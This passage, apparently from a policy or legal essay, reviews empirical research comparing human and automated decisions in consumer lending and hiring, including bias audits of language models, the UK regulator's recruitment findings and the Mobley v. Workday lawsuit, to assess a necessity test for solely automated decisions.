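The first studies of accuracy and fairness also came from inside the industry. Zorn, Gates and Perry (2001), in *Automated Underwriting and Lending Outcomes*, examined how better risk assessment affected groups that lenders had served poorly. According to the trade newsletter Inside Mortgage Finance, the article they published the following year concluded that automated underwriting predicted risk better than the traditional process and discriminated less. Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, whose software they were assessing. The result is plausible,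 since rigid rules about credit blemishes would have excluded many poorer borrowers who went on to repay. But it compares underwriters and software from the 1990s, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

### A randomised trial in car loans

The best direct comparison comes from one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. In 2013 it introduced a system that could replace its underwriters entirely, but it kept them and randomly assigned each application to a person or the machine. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analysed about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans. Because assignment was random, the machine can't have done better simply by receiving safer customers.

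The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of about 10%. The machine's borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a reduction of almost 7%. Defaults reflect only one kind of accuracy, and the study does not measure how many good customers the underwriters or the machine turned away.

Some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more. The machine's interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher on average. On a $10,000 loan over five years at 15% (invented figures), that adds about $140 in interest. This shouldn't count as a gain under an efficiency standard, because the borrower loses what the lender gains. The fall in defaults should count, because a default hurts both of them.

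The underwriters' incentives were part of the problem. Car dealers let lenders compete for each loan, and this lender imposed restrictions on risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win business therefore had reason to favour risky borrowers just below that threshold, and they offered them unusually low rates. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the threshold was eight percentage points lower for the machine than for the underwriters.

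Indarte (2021), an economist who discussed the study at a conference, asked whether the machine did better than the underwriters because of incentives or because it processed information better. This matters for a necessity test because, if incentives were the problem, the lender could have changed them and kept the people. But the machine's lead was larger on complex loans, where default was hard to predict. According to the abstract of *Rise of the Machines* as published in 2025, people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans and fell behind on riskier and more complicated ones. New incentives would probably have closed only part of the gap.

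The advantage of automated underwriting may also depend on stable conditions. In another set of American car loans, it did better than human underwriters before the Covid-19 pandemic and worse after it began. A model trained on borrowers from ordinary years has no data on a sudden shock, whereas an underwriter can learn about it from the news. This is one reason to keep some underwriters even if they usually do worse, and the average results of a trial in normal times would not reflect their value in a shock.

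### Loan examiners and their bonuses

Bad incentives can also make people unfair. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied 45,507 first-time applicants at the branches of a British high-cost lender between 2012 and 2014. The average loan was about £290, at an average annual interest rate of 663%. A rotation system assigned applicants to one of 254 examiners more or less at random, although it sent immigrants to examiners of the same background. Being assigned to the most lenient examiner rather than the strictest raised an applicant's chance of getting a loan by 36 percentage points.

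To detect bias, the researchers compared the profits from applicants whom examiners only just approved. These marginal borrowers should be equally profitable across groups if examiners treat the groups alike, so a group whose marginal borrowers are more profitable must have been held to a higher standard. Marginal immigrants earned the lender £570 more than marginal British-born borrowers, nearly four times as much. Marginal older borrowers earned it £347 more than marginal younger ones. There was no such difference between women and men.

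Dobbie and colleagues trace the bias to the examiners' bonuses, which rose with the number of loans they made and fell with defaults in the first few months. Immigrants and older people were more likely to miss early payments but made the lender more money over time. When the researchers measured success by early defaults, the bias disappeared.

The researchers then simulated what would have happened if software trained to predict long-run profit had chosen the borrowers. The lender would have earned 21% more per applicant, and the bias would have disappeared. But the lender never used the software, and the software had a better target than the examiners did. The lender could have tried paying its examiners for long-run profit, but the researchers think this was probably infeasible because 62% of them left within six months. Someone applying a necessity test would have to decide whether keeping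 staff for longer was a reasonable alternative.

Long-run profit is also a strange measure of success when the interest rate is 663%. About 35% of the first loans ended in default, and much of the profit came from people who kept topping up their debts. An older applicant whom an examiner unfairly refused may have been better off without the loan. The study is good evidence that people can discriminate without disliking anyone, but it doesn't show whether more lending would have helped the applicants.

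### Race and American mortgages

Online mortgage lenders let borrowers apply without meeting anybody, which should remove some opportunities for prejudice. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, tested whether it did. They used loans on which Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a federal insurer covers the losses from default. After accounting for the price of that cover, a lender has little reason to charge riskier borrowers more.

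Black and Latino borrowers still paid significantly higher rates than equally risky white borrowers, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. The gap at online lenders was about the same as at other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller on some federally insured loans. Software can produce such a gap without knowing anyone's race, for example by charging more to people who are unlikely to shop around.

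The 2019 draft of this study was more favourable to automation. Bartlett and colleagues concluded then that algorithms discriminated less on price and that online lenders did not discriminate in approvals at all. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary of that draft, says that lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often. Later work with better data casts doubt on the finding about approvals.

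Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) point out in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that the approval gaps in Bartlett and colleagues' study do not account for credit scores. Their own confidential data cover nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 and include credit scores, debts and the recommendation that government-backed underwriting software gave in each case before a human underwriter made the final decision.

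Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones. When the researchers compared applicants with similar finances and the same software recommendation, the gap shrank to about two percentage points. Missing information, such as an applicant's savings, explains at least some of the remaining gap. A comparable study from the early 1990s had found a gap of about eight points. Bhutta and colleagues still reported a small remaining gap in the version they published in 2025.

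The software's recommendations do not use race or neighbourhood. If lenders had followed them exactly, the gap in refusals between Black and white applicants would still have been about nine percentage points, almost the same as the actual gap. The software used credit scores, and the average Black applicant's score was about 40 points lower. Full automation would have given underwriters no chance to treat similar applicants differently, but barely changed the overall gap. Returning every decision to people would not have closed it either, since they looked at the same credit scores.

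But the underwriters' freedom to depart from the software had a drawback. Among applicants the software recommended, lenders were more likely to refuse minorities than similar white applicants. Among those it did not recommend, they were more likely to approve white applicants. Some of these departures may have had good reasons that the data don't show. Removing face-to-face contact might not have helped, because the researchers found no clear sign that online lenders had smaller unexplained gaps.

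*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used American mortgage records to compare a traditional statistical model of default with machine learning, which can find more complicated patterns. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the change. In a VoxEU article, the researchers explain that interest rates would become more unequal, while disadvantaged groups would have better access to mortgages. With a better model, a lender may find that someone it previously refused is a reasonable risk at a high interest rate. These are predictions from a model of the market, and they compare two kinds of software, so they aren't evidence about whether to keep loan officers.

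### Small businesses in the pandemic

The clearest gains in access come from a programme in which lenders did not have to assess credit risk. In 2020, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program offered businesses loans through private lenders and guaranteed every loan. A firm's payroll determined the size of its loan. Lenders only had to check the paperwork and decide whom to serve first, but some received 100 to 1,000 times their normal number of applications.

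Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied lending to Black-owned firms, which they identified mostly from owners' names and locations. Highly automated online lenders made 17.4% of all the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms. On its own, this difference could just mean that Black owners preferred to apply online.

Two other comparisons make that explanation less likely. When some small banks automated their paperwork partway through the programme, the share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms rose by six percentage points, from 4.4%, relative to similar banks that did not automate. Allowing for the firms' size and location reduces the effect to 4.3 points, which still nearly doubles the share. The second comparison used about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had sent to lenders more or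 less at random. Conventional lenders were 12% less likely to fund a Black-owned firm than a similar firm with another owner, while online lenders showed no difference.

The improvement had several causes. Automation made small loans cheaper to process, and Black-owned firms tended to need small loans. It also helped lenders reach areas where they had no branches. And it seems to have reduced the influence of prejudice, since the improvement was larger in places with more hostility towards Black people. One author worked for Ocrolus, a company that processes documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. That is a reason for caution, but the comparison between banks also uses public loan records.

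This finding is compatible with the small gaps that Bhutta and colleagues found in mortgages because the settings differ. Mortgage lenders must report their decisions to regulators and already receive a recommendation from software. In the pandemic programme, overwhelmed bank staff chose whom to help first with hardly any guidance. Discretion probably does more harm when nobody monitors how people use it.

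The pandemic software read documents and checked payrolls but made no predictions, so the study supports automating paperwork much more directly than it supports letting a model judge people. A bank could have gained much of the speed while leaving difficult decisions to a person.

### Letting people adjust the software

A lender can also keep its staff and give them a recommendation from software. Costello, Down and Mehta tested this in *Machine + Man* (2019) with 428 firms that let their business customers pay later. The firms used a credit-scoring service that recommended how much credit each customer should get. The researchers randomly chose half of the firms and gave their staff a slider to raise or lower the recommended amount. The other half saw only the recommendation.

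Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among firms with the slider than among the others. The improvement came from the most obscure customers, small private firms with no social media accounts. Staff had information about them that the model lacked. One customer, for instance, was grateful for a supplier's generous terms at the start and had promised that "we will eventually pay you guys". Staff made no measurable difference for private firms that had social media accounts.

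Staff did worse than the recommendation when several suppliers were competing for the same customer. Total orders rose faster at the firms with the slider, so staff may have accepted more risk on purpose. The experiment was short, and one of the researchers sat on the scoring company's advisory board. The experiment also did not compare the model alone with people alone, because firms without the slider could still depart from the recommendation and often did.

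Later studies broadly agree that people help when they know something the model doesn't. A lender to small businesses in the Chinese province of Zhejiang used loan officers alone until 2020, then AI alone from 2021. In mid-2023 it put loan officers back in charge, with recommendations from the AI. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2025), Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that the officers added more profit when they had information that is hard to put in a database, such as an explanation for a lawsuit, and less when they had conflicts of interest. A lender can also automate completely and later reverse the decision, at least while experienced loan officers are still available to hire.

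In a field experiment by information systems researcher Tian Lu, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when prompted to question the AI's advice than when encouraged to accept it, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

### The people who never got a loan

All of these comparisons face what researchers call the selective labels problem. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

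Suppose a lender's staff approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of them default (all the figures in this example are invented). The lender then tests some software on its old records. The software would also approve 600 people. It agrees with the staff about 500 of them, of whom 40 defaulted. It would drop 100 whom the staff approved, 20 of whom defaulted, and replace them with 100 whom the staff refused. Nobody knows how many of those 100 would have defaulted, and the comparison depends on them entirely:

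| Defaults among the 100 new borrowers | Total defaults with the software | Default rate | Compared with the staff's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 8.3% | Better |
| 20 | 60 | 10% | The same |
| 40 | 80 | 13.3% | Worse |

The gap can't be reliably filled with the results of approved borrowers who had similar records, because the 100 might have behaved differently. The staff may have refused them for a reason that isn't in the records, such as a job that was about to end. They may also have approved other applicants with poor records because of something unrecorded in their favour. If so, software that learns from those approved borrowers will overestimate how likely applicants with poor records are to repay in general.

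Dobbie and colleagues solved part of the problem by using the differences between examiners. Suppose a lenient examiner and a strict one each see 100 similar applicants, and the lenient one approves 80 while the strict one approves 50. The lender knows what happened to all 80 of the lenient examiner's borrowers. Researchers can remove the 30 that the software rates worst and compare the remaining 50 with the strict examiner's 50. This works only if the lenient examiner would approve everyone the strict one would. Researchers also learn nothing about the 20 applicants the lenient examiner refused.

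The car lender's trial assigned applicants at random to a person or a machine, so the two groups were alike and we can fairly compare the loans that resulted. But only about 7% of the applications became loans. Some of the others must have come from people who would have repaid, and we can't tell from the trial whether the person or the machine refused more of them. To find out, a lender would have to approve a random selection of the people it wanted to refuse, and accept the losses.

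Accuracy can also vary between groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants in the American mortgage market. The main cause is that these applicants' credit files show few past loans or cards, and a better model can't do much about that. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the gap in approval rates for disadvantaged groups.

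The evidence is mixed on whether people should decide the cases with thin files. Staff with the slider helped in roughly those cases, but the car underwriters did worst on loans where default was hard to predict. This may be because the suppliers in the slider experiment had dealt with their customers, while a car underwriter mostly saw only the form that the machine used. A loan officer can ask an applicant for more information, such as rent receipts, but lenders can also improve the form. Fannie Mae's software did not consider rent payments in 2018 and 2019, but it does now.

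### Language models as underwriters

The software in most of these studies was built to predict default from financial data. A general-purpose language model can also judge loan applications, but its judgments may reflect patterns learned in training that have nothing to do with credit. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes a Lehigh University experiment in which researchers gave leading commercial language models loan applications that were identical except for the applicant's race. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest.

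A simple instruction to avoid bias greatly reduced the difference, but a lender has to know about the problem before it can write that instruction. The models tested are two years old, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment tested only fairness and included no human underwriters, so it can't show that people would have done better. It does show that evidence about one kind of software doesn't automatically apply to another, so a lender that replaces its scoring model with a language model should not cite the car trial to defend that decision.

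### What a necessity test would have done

The evidence suggests that automation does reduce running costs, as the lender's calculation assumes, but that many of the savings come from handling documents. A lender can automate that work and still have a person make the decision, so only the remaining savings are a reason for solely automated decisions. None of these studies measures the two kinds of savings separately.

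The evidence on errors supports automation but is incomplete. If each default on a car loan costs the lender and the borrower $5,000 in total (an invented figure), the machine's 1.6-point advantage is worth $80 a loan, far more than the $20 a decision that the imaginary lender saved in running costs. But the $80 leaves out the losses of creditworthy people who were refused.

A strict necessity test would probably have allowed several of the gains. People could not have processed the pandemic applications in time, and mortgage underwriters in the 1990s seem to have been less accurate than the software. The British lender is harder to judge, because a better bonus scheme might have made its examiners fairer without automation.

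In the car trial, the test would have kept people on simple, low-risk loans, where they matched the machine, and let the lender automate the difficult loans, where they did worse. The applicants with the most at stake would have been the first to lose their human decision. Most people would instead expect software to do the routine work and people to handle the hard cases. Some car lenders divide the work that way, automating applications above a certain credit score and giving underwriters the rest. A defender of the test could reply that matching the machine is not enough if human decisions cost more, but that brings cost back into the test.

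The test would have prevented few of the harms in these studies. Black and Latino borrowers paid too much at both online and ordinary lenders. Thin credit files lead to errors by loan officers who rely on scores as well as by software. For these harms, it is more useful to compare a system with a fairer one. The test would have been more useful if a lender had wanted to use the language models from the Lehigh experiment, because the lender would have had to explain why its existing underwriters were not good enough.

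Timing is the other difficulty. The car lender could prove that its machine was better only because it had already used it to decide about a million applications. If the law had required that proof before the first decision, the lender could have tested the machine only on old records, which don't show whether the people its underwriters had refused would have repaid.

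## What happened when employers automated?

Lenders eventually find out whether each borrower repaid, but employers have no equally clear record of whether they hired the right people, and they usually learn nothing more about the applicants they rejected. Researchers can still test whether employers are fair by sending them similar applications under different names.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company and sent each vacancy four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Within 30 days, employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names.

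The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Companies that handled callbacks centrally had much smaller racial gaps. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some employers could become fairer by reorganising their recruiters instead of replacing them.

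These companies took applications through websites, and some may already have sorted them with software, so the results may not measure human judgement alone. But the gaps varied little between the outside firms that ran the websites, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening software caused the differences between companies. The experiment can't show whether employers contacted the people who would have done the job best, because the applicants were fictitious.

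### Job tests that managers could overrule

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) examined whether software chooses better workers by studying 15 companies that hired people for the same low-skilled service job. They could not name the job, but they compare it to data entry or call-centre work. The companies introduced an online test of technical skills, personality and reasoning, and an algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the score but could still hire anyone they preferred.

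The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that did not yet. Across nearly 266,000 hires, Hoffman and colleagues found that people hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. That is a large gain in a job where the median worker left after 99 days, including a few weeks of paid training.

The researchers then measured how often managers overruled the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone ahead of a rejected applicant with a better score, then divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each has passed over four greens for a yellow, which makes four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, so her exception rate is 40%. The average rate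 in the study was 22%.

The managers who overruled the test most often had hires who left sooner. If they had overruled it only when they knew something it had missed, their hires should have been the best. The researchers could not see who had been offered a job, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. They tried to allow for this, but they did not have a randomised trial.

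A manager still chose every worker in the study, so it is better evidence for giving managers a test, and perhaps limiting how often they can overrule it, than for letting the test hire people by itself. The staff who adjusted credit recommendations with a slider did better, but they knew their customers, while a recruiter may have met an applicant only once.

### Letting software choose whom to interview

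*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) tested software that a large company had trained to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. During the experiment, in randomly chosen cases, the software overrode the company's experienced screeners on whom to interview.

Candidates picked only by the software were 14% more likely to pass than those picked by both the software and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and were more productive once hired. The experiment partly avoids the selective labels problem, because the company interviewed people its screeners would have rejected. Employers can do this at much less risk than lenders, since a wasted interview takes a few hours of staff time, while a bad loan may lose most of the money lent.

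The software also picked more women, members of racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious universities, even though it had learned from the decisions of screeners biased against them. Cowgill attributes this to the screeners being inconsistent as well as biased. To use invented figures, suppose they interview half the graduates of famous universities but only one in twenty of everyone else, chosen more or less on a whim. If 40% of the interviewees from the first group pass and 60% of those from the second do, software can learn from the results that the screeners underrate people from other universities. If the screeners had never interviewed such people, the software would have had no evidence against the bias and would probably have copied it.

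An employer can have software deliberately select some candidates of a kind it has rarely interviewed, rather than rely on its screeners' whims, because seeing how they do will improve the software's later choices. Economists tried this on past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Software that picked only the safest-looking candidates chose people who were more likely to be hired than the recruiters' choices, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. Software that also picked less familiar kinds of candidates still improved on the recruiters' results, and it selected a more diverse group. Both results are estimates from old records, since neither kind of software made real decisions.

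A necessity test would probably have allowed the system in Cowgill's experiment, because the human screeners were not an equally effective alternative. Cowgill found no group of candidates that the screeners judged better than the software did. But a much simpler formula, using only a few facts from each résumé, could reproduce 70% to 90% of the productivity gain. The company could publish such a formula, and applicants could check whether it had been applied correctly. The company might never have found the right formula, though, without first building the complicated system. The formula also would not satisfy someone who wants a person to exercise judgement, because even a person applying it would only be adding up points.

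### Interviews with software

Software can also conduct the interview and leave the decision to a person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

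When given a choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI interviewer. This supports Huq's suggestion that some people find a machine easier to face than a stranger with power over them. But the applicants may have cared mostly about convenience, and they were choosing only who would ask the questions, so their choice is little evidence of whether they would have let software make the decision.

Avery, an economist at Monash University, and colleagues also found that AI can help applicants while people still judge them. In their field experiments, the gap between men's and women's application completion rates narrowed when applicants knew that AI would assess them. A survey suggested that women expected more bias from human evaluators. The evaluators did rate women lower than men, but that gap closed when the researchers showed them the AI's scores. The AI would have to be substantially biased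 against women to produce a less diverse result than people did without it.

These results complicate the necessity test because they add a third option, recruiters assisted by AI, to the usual choice between staff and a solely automated system. If assisted recruiters do as well as software alone, an employer can't justify removing recruiters by showing that they do worse without AI.

### What counts as a good hire

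A good hire is harder to define than a repaid loan, which is a crude measure but one that lenders and borrowers agree on. Hoffman and colleagues measured how long people stayed, so a talented worker who left after two months for a better job counted as a failure. They had output data for only about a quarter of the hires, and in that group, workers with green scores produced no more per hour than those with red scores. This may be because managers hired only the most impressive red applicants, which would hide a real difference, or because the test predicted patience better than skill.

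Cowgill's main measure was whether candidates passed the company's interviews, so it depends on the interviewers' judgement. If they preferred people like themselves, software trained to predict their decisions would reproduce that preference. The later figures on productivity make this less worrying in Cowgill's experiment, but many employers have no such figures.

*A Brave New World of Hiring*, an experiment with recorded video interviews, used a broader measure, the applicants' later success in finding work. An AI tool predicted this substantially better than recruiters did. The measure also covers people whom the original employer would have rejected. But it partly reflects other employers' prejudices, so a tool could score well by predicting whom the labour market favours.

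Greater accuracy also benefits applicants as a group less in hiring than in lending. A lender that gets better at recognising reliable borrowers can make more loans, but an employer with 100 vacancies hires 100 people either way. When better software finds a stronger candidate, somebody else misses out on the job. In the lender's calculation, L included the losses of both the lender and the applicants. For an employer, much of the applicants' share cancels out, and the employer keeps most of the gain.

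Workers also benefit from jobs that suit them, and the company in Cowgill's experiment hired more people when it used the software. But the best reason to let accuracy justify automation when savings don't is that applicants share the benefit, and that reason is weaker in hiring. It matters more to applicants whether the mistakes keep affecting the same people.

### Language models that rank résumés

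Audits of language models differ on which applicants the models favour. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) put names associated with Black and white men and women on more than 500 résumés and had three models match the résumés to job descriptions. The models favoured white names in 85% of the tests and women's names in 11%. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) had several leading models assess applications for teaching jobs and found moderate differences that tended to favour women and minority candidates.

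The results differ partly because the researchers tested different kinds of model. Wilson and Caliskan audited models that turn each résumé and job description into a list of numbers, and the score was how close the two lists were. A name changes the numbers, so any associations the model learned between names and occupations can affect the score directly. Gaebler and colleagues tested chat models, which write an assessment. Developers train chat models to avoid discrimination, and this training may sometimes overcorrect.

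Race and gender can also interact. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* (2025) describes a randomised test in which five leading models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men but gave Black men lower scores. An audit that reported only the averages for women and for Black applicants could miss that Black men did worst.

The instructions also make a difference. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details to the instructions, such as a company description and a requirement to be selective. Models that had seemed fair in a simpler test then favoured women and Black candidates, recommending interviews at rates that differed by up to 12%. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably prevent this, though it had worked much better in the Lehigh mortgage experiment, where the task was simpler.

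Being selective can also magnify the effect of a small bias. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a certain kind of name adds a tenth of a standard deviation (an invented figure) to an applicant's score. If the employer interviews the top half of applicants, the chance of an interview for people with such names rises from 50% to 54%, a relative increase of 8%. If it interviews only the top tenth, their chance rises from 10% to almost 12%, a relative increase of nearly 20%. The same model can therefore look almost fair or clearly biased in an audit, depending on the share of applicants the employer interviews.

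Developers have since replaced most of these models, so an employer can't assume that a new one is biased in the same direction, or that it is fair. Most of the audits also didn't compare the models with recruiters reading the same résumés. Adding a recruiter wouldn't necessarily correct the bias, either. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 528 participants that people tend to follow biased recommendations.

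Shared software creates a further risk. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, discrimination was concentrated in certain companies, so a Black applicant could do better by applying elsewhere. If most employers used the same biased model in the same way, applying elsewhere would help much less. A model less biased than the average recruiter could then still do more harm to the people it was biased against.

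### Rejections that nobody reads

Between March 2025 and January 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, discussed automated decisions in recruitment with more than 30 employers that had agreed to talk. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions, although most believed that they were not. Employers often say that their software only advises and that a person decides.

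The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, describes how this happens. A tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager is trained to review them all. But she is busy, so she studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The green candidates get a human decision, but the red ones' rejections are in effect solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button.

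People therefore review mainly the candidates who are about to succeed. If being judged by a machine is a burden, it falls on the candidates who are also rejected. This is understandable, because hiring managers need to find someone good, and reading the weakest applications is an inefficient way to do that. The ICO says that employers must either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or provide the legal safeguards for automated decisions. Many employers had not provided these safeguards because they did not think they were making automated decisions.

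If software rejects everyone who answers "no" to a question about a required qualification, the ICO's *Key findings* does not count the result as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate. This is sensible for a question about the legal right to work, but Duke Power's high school diploma requirement was also a fixed rule. Data protection law may therefore not apply to a requirement that the employer would have to justify under discrimination law.

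These findings came from voluntary talks, not an audit. The employers who agreed to talk may have been more careful than average, so the problem could be worse elsewhere. The regulator examined the employers' procedures and did not look for people who had been harmed, so we don't know how many of the candidates rated red deserved an interview.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case also concerns who makes the decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the recruitment software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software without success. Some rejections allegedly arrived within hours (BIN 1340 Dayton, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

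Workday says its customers choose whom to reject, but Judge Rita Lin has let Mobley argue that Workday is its customers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim of disparate impact.

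In June 2026 Lin also let most of the newer claims go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One claim alleges that the software can screen out disabled people by relying on indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in their employment history. A recruiter could ask an applicant to explain a gap, but could also reject the applicant without asking, so the advantage of a human decision depends on whether recruiters ask.

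In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of much larger groups of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November. It also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined an age discrimination claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. The company adds that each employer decides which features to turn on, and that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from employers that had never used the AI features.

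Those similar experiences are weaker evidence than Workday suggests. In 2024, employers using its software received more than 356 million applications and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications, so rejection is the usual result with or without AI. Mobley's long run of rejections is therefore also weak evidence of discrimination on its own.

The plaintiffs will find it hard to get better evidence. Workday says the data it gave them do not include applicants' ages. Law360 reports that a judge also let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests because attorney-client privilege protects them. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates, and will hear arguments about the groups on 9 March 2027.

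The case shows a practical weakness of a rule limited to solely automated decisions. The vendor can say the employer decides, the employer can say its managers decide, and a rejected applicant cannot see whether any manager read her application. Mobley avoids this problem because American discrimination law also covers software that only assists with decisions.

### A need that automation created

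Employers' best argument for automation is often that they receive so many applications. The ICO found that employers mainly used automated tools for graduate recruitment and for jobs that attract many applicants. One company received about 10,000 applications for 100 places. Some employers had stopped using automated recruitment because they no longer needed it, so they were able to reverse the decision.

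Job applications have been rising. The Institute of Student Employers, a British association, counted an average of 140 applications for each graduate vacancy in 2024, 59% more than the year before. In June 2025, The New York Times reported that applications through LinkedIn had increased by more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. Language models probably contributed, because they can write a cover letter in seconds. But people also apply for more jobs when work is scarce, and one-click applications existed before chatbots, so these figures can't show how much of the rise AI caused.

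Recruiters now have more applications to read, and they also learn less from each one. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a website where freelancers bid for work. Before language models spread, employers would pay more for freelancers who carefully tailored their applications to the job. They later stopped doing so, presumably because anyone could produce such an application.

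In an invented example, 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, and a recruiter needs five minutes to read an application.

| Applications per person | Applications per job | Time to read them | Share of people who get a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 8 hours | 10% |
| 50 | 500 | 42 hours | 10% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 83 hours | 10% |

The tenfold increase in applications creates no jobs and leaves the average applicant's chances unchanged. But nobody can safely cut back, because a person who sends ten applications while everyone else sends 100 will probably lose out. Each employer then buys software to handle the volume. Applicants who expect software to reject them have more reason to apply everywhere, which makes it even less practical for employers to read applications by hand.

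An employer that receives 1,000 chatbot-written applications would find it very expensive to read them all, much like the flooded employer in the European regulators' example. If the law ignored this expense, the employer would have to hire more recruiters because applicants used chatbots, and small employers would probably suffer most.

But if employers can pass a necessity test with this argument alone, the test will gradually stop restraining anyone, because every employer could point to a flood of applications that automation helped create. The criminal law often limits the defence of necessity for people who carelessly caused the emergency they were trying to escape. Similarly, an employer that advertises everywhere, accepts one-click applications and sets no limit on them has helped to cause its own flood, so it has a weaker claim than a small charity whose vacancy unexpectedly spread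 online.

Whether an employer needs AI also depends on how it describes its aim. If it wants to consider every applicant, software that rejects 9,000 people without anyone reading their applications may not achieve that. If it wants to fill 100 jobs with good people, it may not need to assess all 10,000 applicants. An employer with that many applicants needs some way to narrow the pool, but not necessarily AI to judge the people in it.

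### Fewer applications instead of faster reading

Employers could instead limit how many applications each person may send. Google has limited candidates to three applications every 30 days. This discourages people from applying for every vacancy at one company, but does little if 10,000 people each apply once. A limit across the whole market would do more. Applicants to British universities, for example, can normally choose at most five courses through the shared admissions service. They have to choose the places they most want, which also makes each application more informative. Competing employers would find it much harder to agree on such a limit, though a large job site could impose one on its users.

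An employer can also close a vacancy after the first 500 applications. This is easy, but it favors people who can apply immediately, including those who use software to do it. Someone who works during the day or hears about the job late may not get to apply.

Work samples ask candidates to do a small part of the job, such as answering a difficult customer's letter. They measure something closer to job performance than a cover letter does. The effort discourages people who aren't interested, but it may also discourage people with children or two jobs. Candidates can have a language model do the task unless the employer supervises them, and somebody has to mark the results either way. Work samples are therefore more useful for choosing among 200 applicants than for reducing 10,000 to 200.

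A lottery can make that first reduction. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants for the 100 graduate places would do the job well (an invented figure). The employer draws 1,000 names at random, and recruiters read those applications in about 83 hours. The draw will include about 200 people who would do well, twice as many as the employer needs. But if the employer wants the best 100 of all 10,000, the draw will include about ten. A lottery therefore suits jobs that many applicants could do well, but would be a poor way to choose a surgeon. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, already uses a lottery to choose which of the applications that meet its standard will receive small grants.

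A lottery rejects 9,000 people at random, which will anger a strong candidate. But it doesn't give her a low score, and because everyone has the same chance, it has no built-in tendency to disadvantage a protected group. Whether it is less intrusive than software depends on what applicants object to. Someone who resents being profiled should prefer the lottery, while someone who wants her merits to count may prefer even a mediocre algorithm.

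None of these methods is clearly as effective as a good screening system. They may still be good enough to defeat a claim that the system is necessary under Lazar's weighted test, particularly if the employer has no reliable measure of how much better its system chooses. A lottery could help provide that measure. If recruiters interviewed some of the randomly chosen applicants without seeing the software's scores, the results would show how often the software rejects people the employer would have wanted to hire.

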